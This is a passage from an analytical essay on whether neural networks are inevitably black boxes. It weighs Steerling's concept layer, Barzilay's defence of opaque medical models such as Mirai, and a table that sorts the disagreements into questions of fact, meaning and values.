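Steerling's last step is readable and the same step in an ordinary language model is not, which is good evidence that some of today's opacity is avoidable. This doesn't answer the size argument, because a concept layer can organise a model's knowledge without reducing the amount. Adebayo overstates the result in calling the model "fully transparent by design", given the 32 layers below the concepts. He also reports that suppressing concepts cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%. This is evidence that people can control the model, but they might be able to do so without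 understanding it.

Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at MIT who worked on the breast cancer model Mirai, instead calls the black-box problem "a myth" in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, an article from around the end of 2019. She argues that researchers have many methods for interpreting a network's results, and that doctors don't need to know how a system reaches its decisions because they already use technology they don't understand, such as MRI machines.

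The heat maps that looked much the same for trained and random networks showed that having many methods proves little. In the same article, Lipton similarly complains that people choose whichever picture "looks like what they wanted to see in the first place".

Barzilay's point about doctors is stronger. A doctor can reasonably rely on a test with a good record, and Barzilay argues that it would be a mistake to give up a useful model because it detects patterns too subtle for the human eye. But the comparison with MRI machines has a weakness, because although a doctor may not understand the machine, physicists and engineers do, and they can work out why it has produced a bad image. When Mirai performed worse in Mexican women, nobody could inspect the model and explain why. Barzilay's argument gives doctors a reason to use some black-box models even though they remain opaque.

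### Which disagreements are about facts

One way to tell whether a disagreement is about facts or words is to ask whether the two sides expect different results from the same experiment. Olah and a more optimistic researcher would expect different results from a search for features that are active once in a million requests. Humphreys and Adolfi could agree about the results of every experiment on a network and still disagree about whether anyone understands it.

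| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can tools find a model's rarest features? | Fact | Planting rare behaviours and counting how many the tools find |
| Are small, accurate circuits easy to find in trained networks? | Fact | Proving guarantees for larger networks, and recording how the time needed grows |
| Can scientists learn concepts that a network has discovered? | Fact | Teaching studies outside chess, with a comparison group |
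| Can a model that is readable throughout match an opaque one? | Fact | Training matched pairs with the same data and compute |
| Does understanding a model require knowing every relevant step? | Meaning | Choosing a definition that suits the purpose |
| Would a scan that finds most problems mean the black-box problem is solved? | Meaning | Stating which problems, and how reliably the scan finds them |
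| Should a hospital use an accurate model that nobody can explain? | Values | Comparing the harm from its unexplained errors with the harm from doing without it |

The last question would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts and definitions. Two hospitals could have the same figures for both models, and one could choose Mirai because it is more accurate while the other chose AsymMirai because a radiologist can trace its score to a place on the mammogram.
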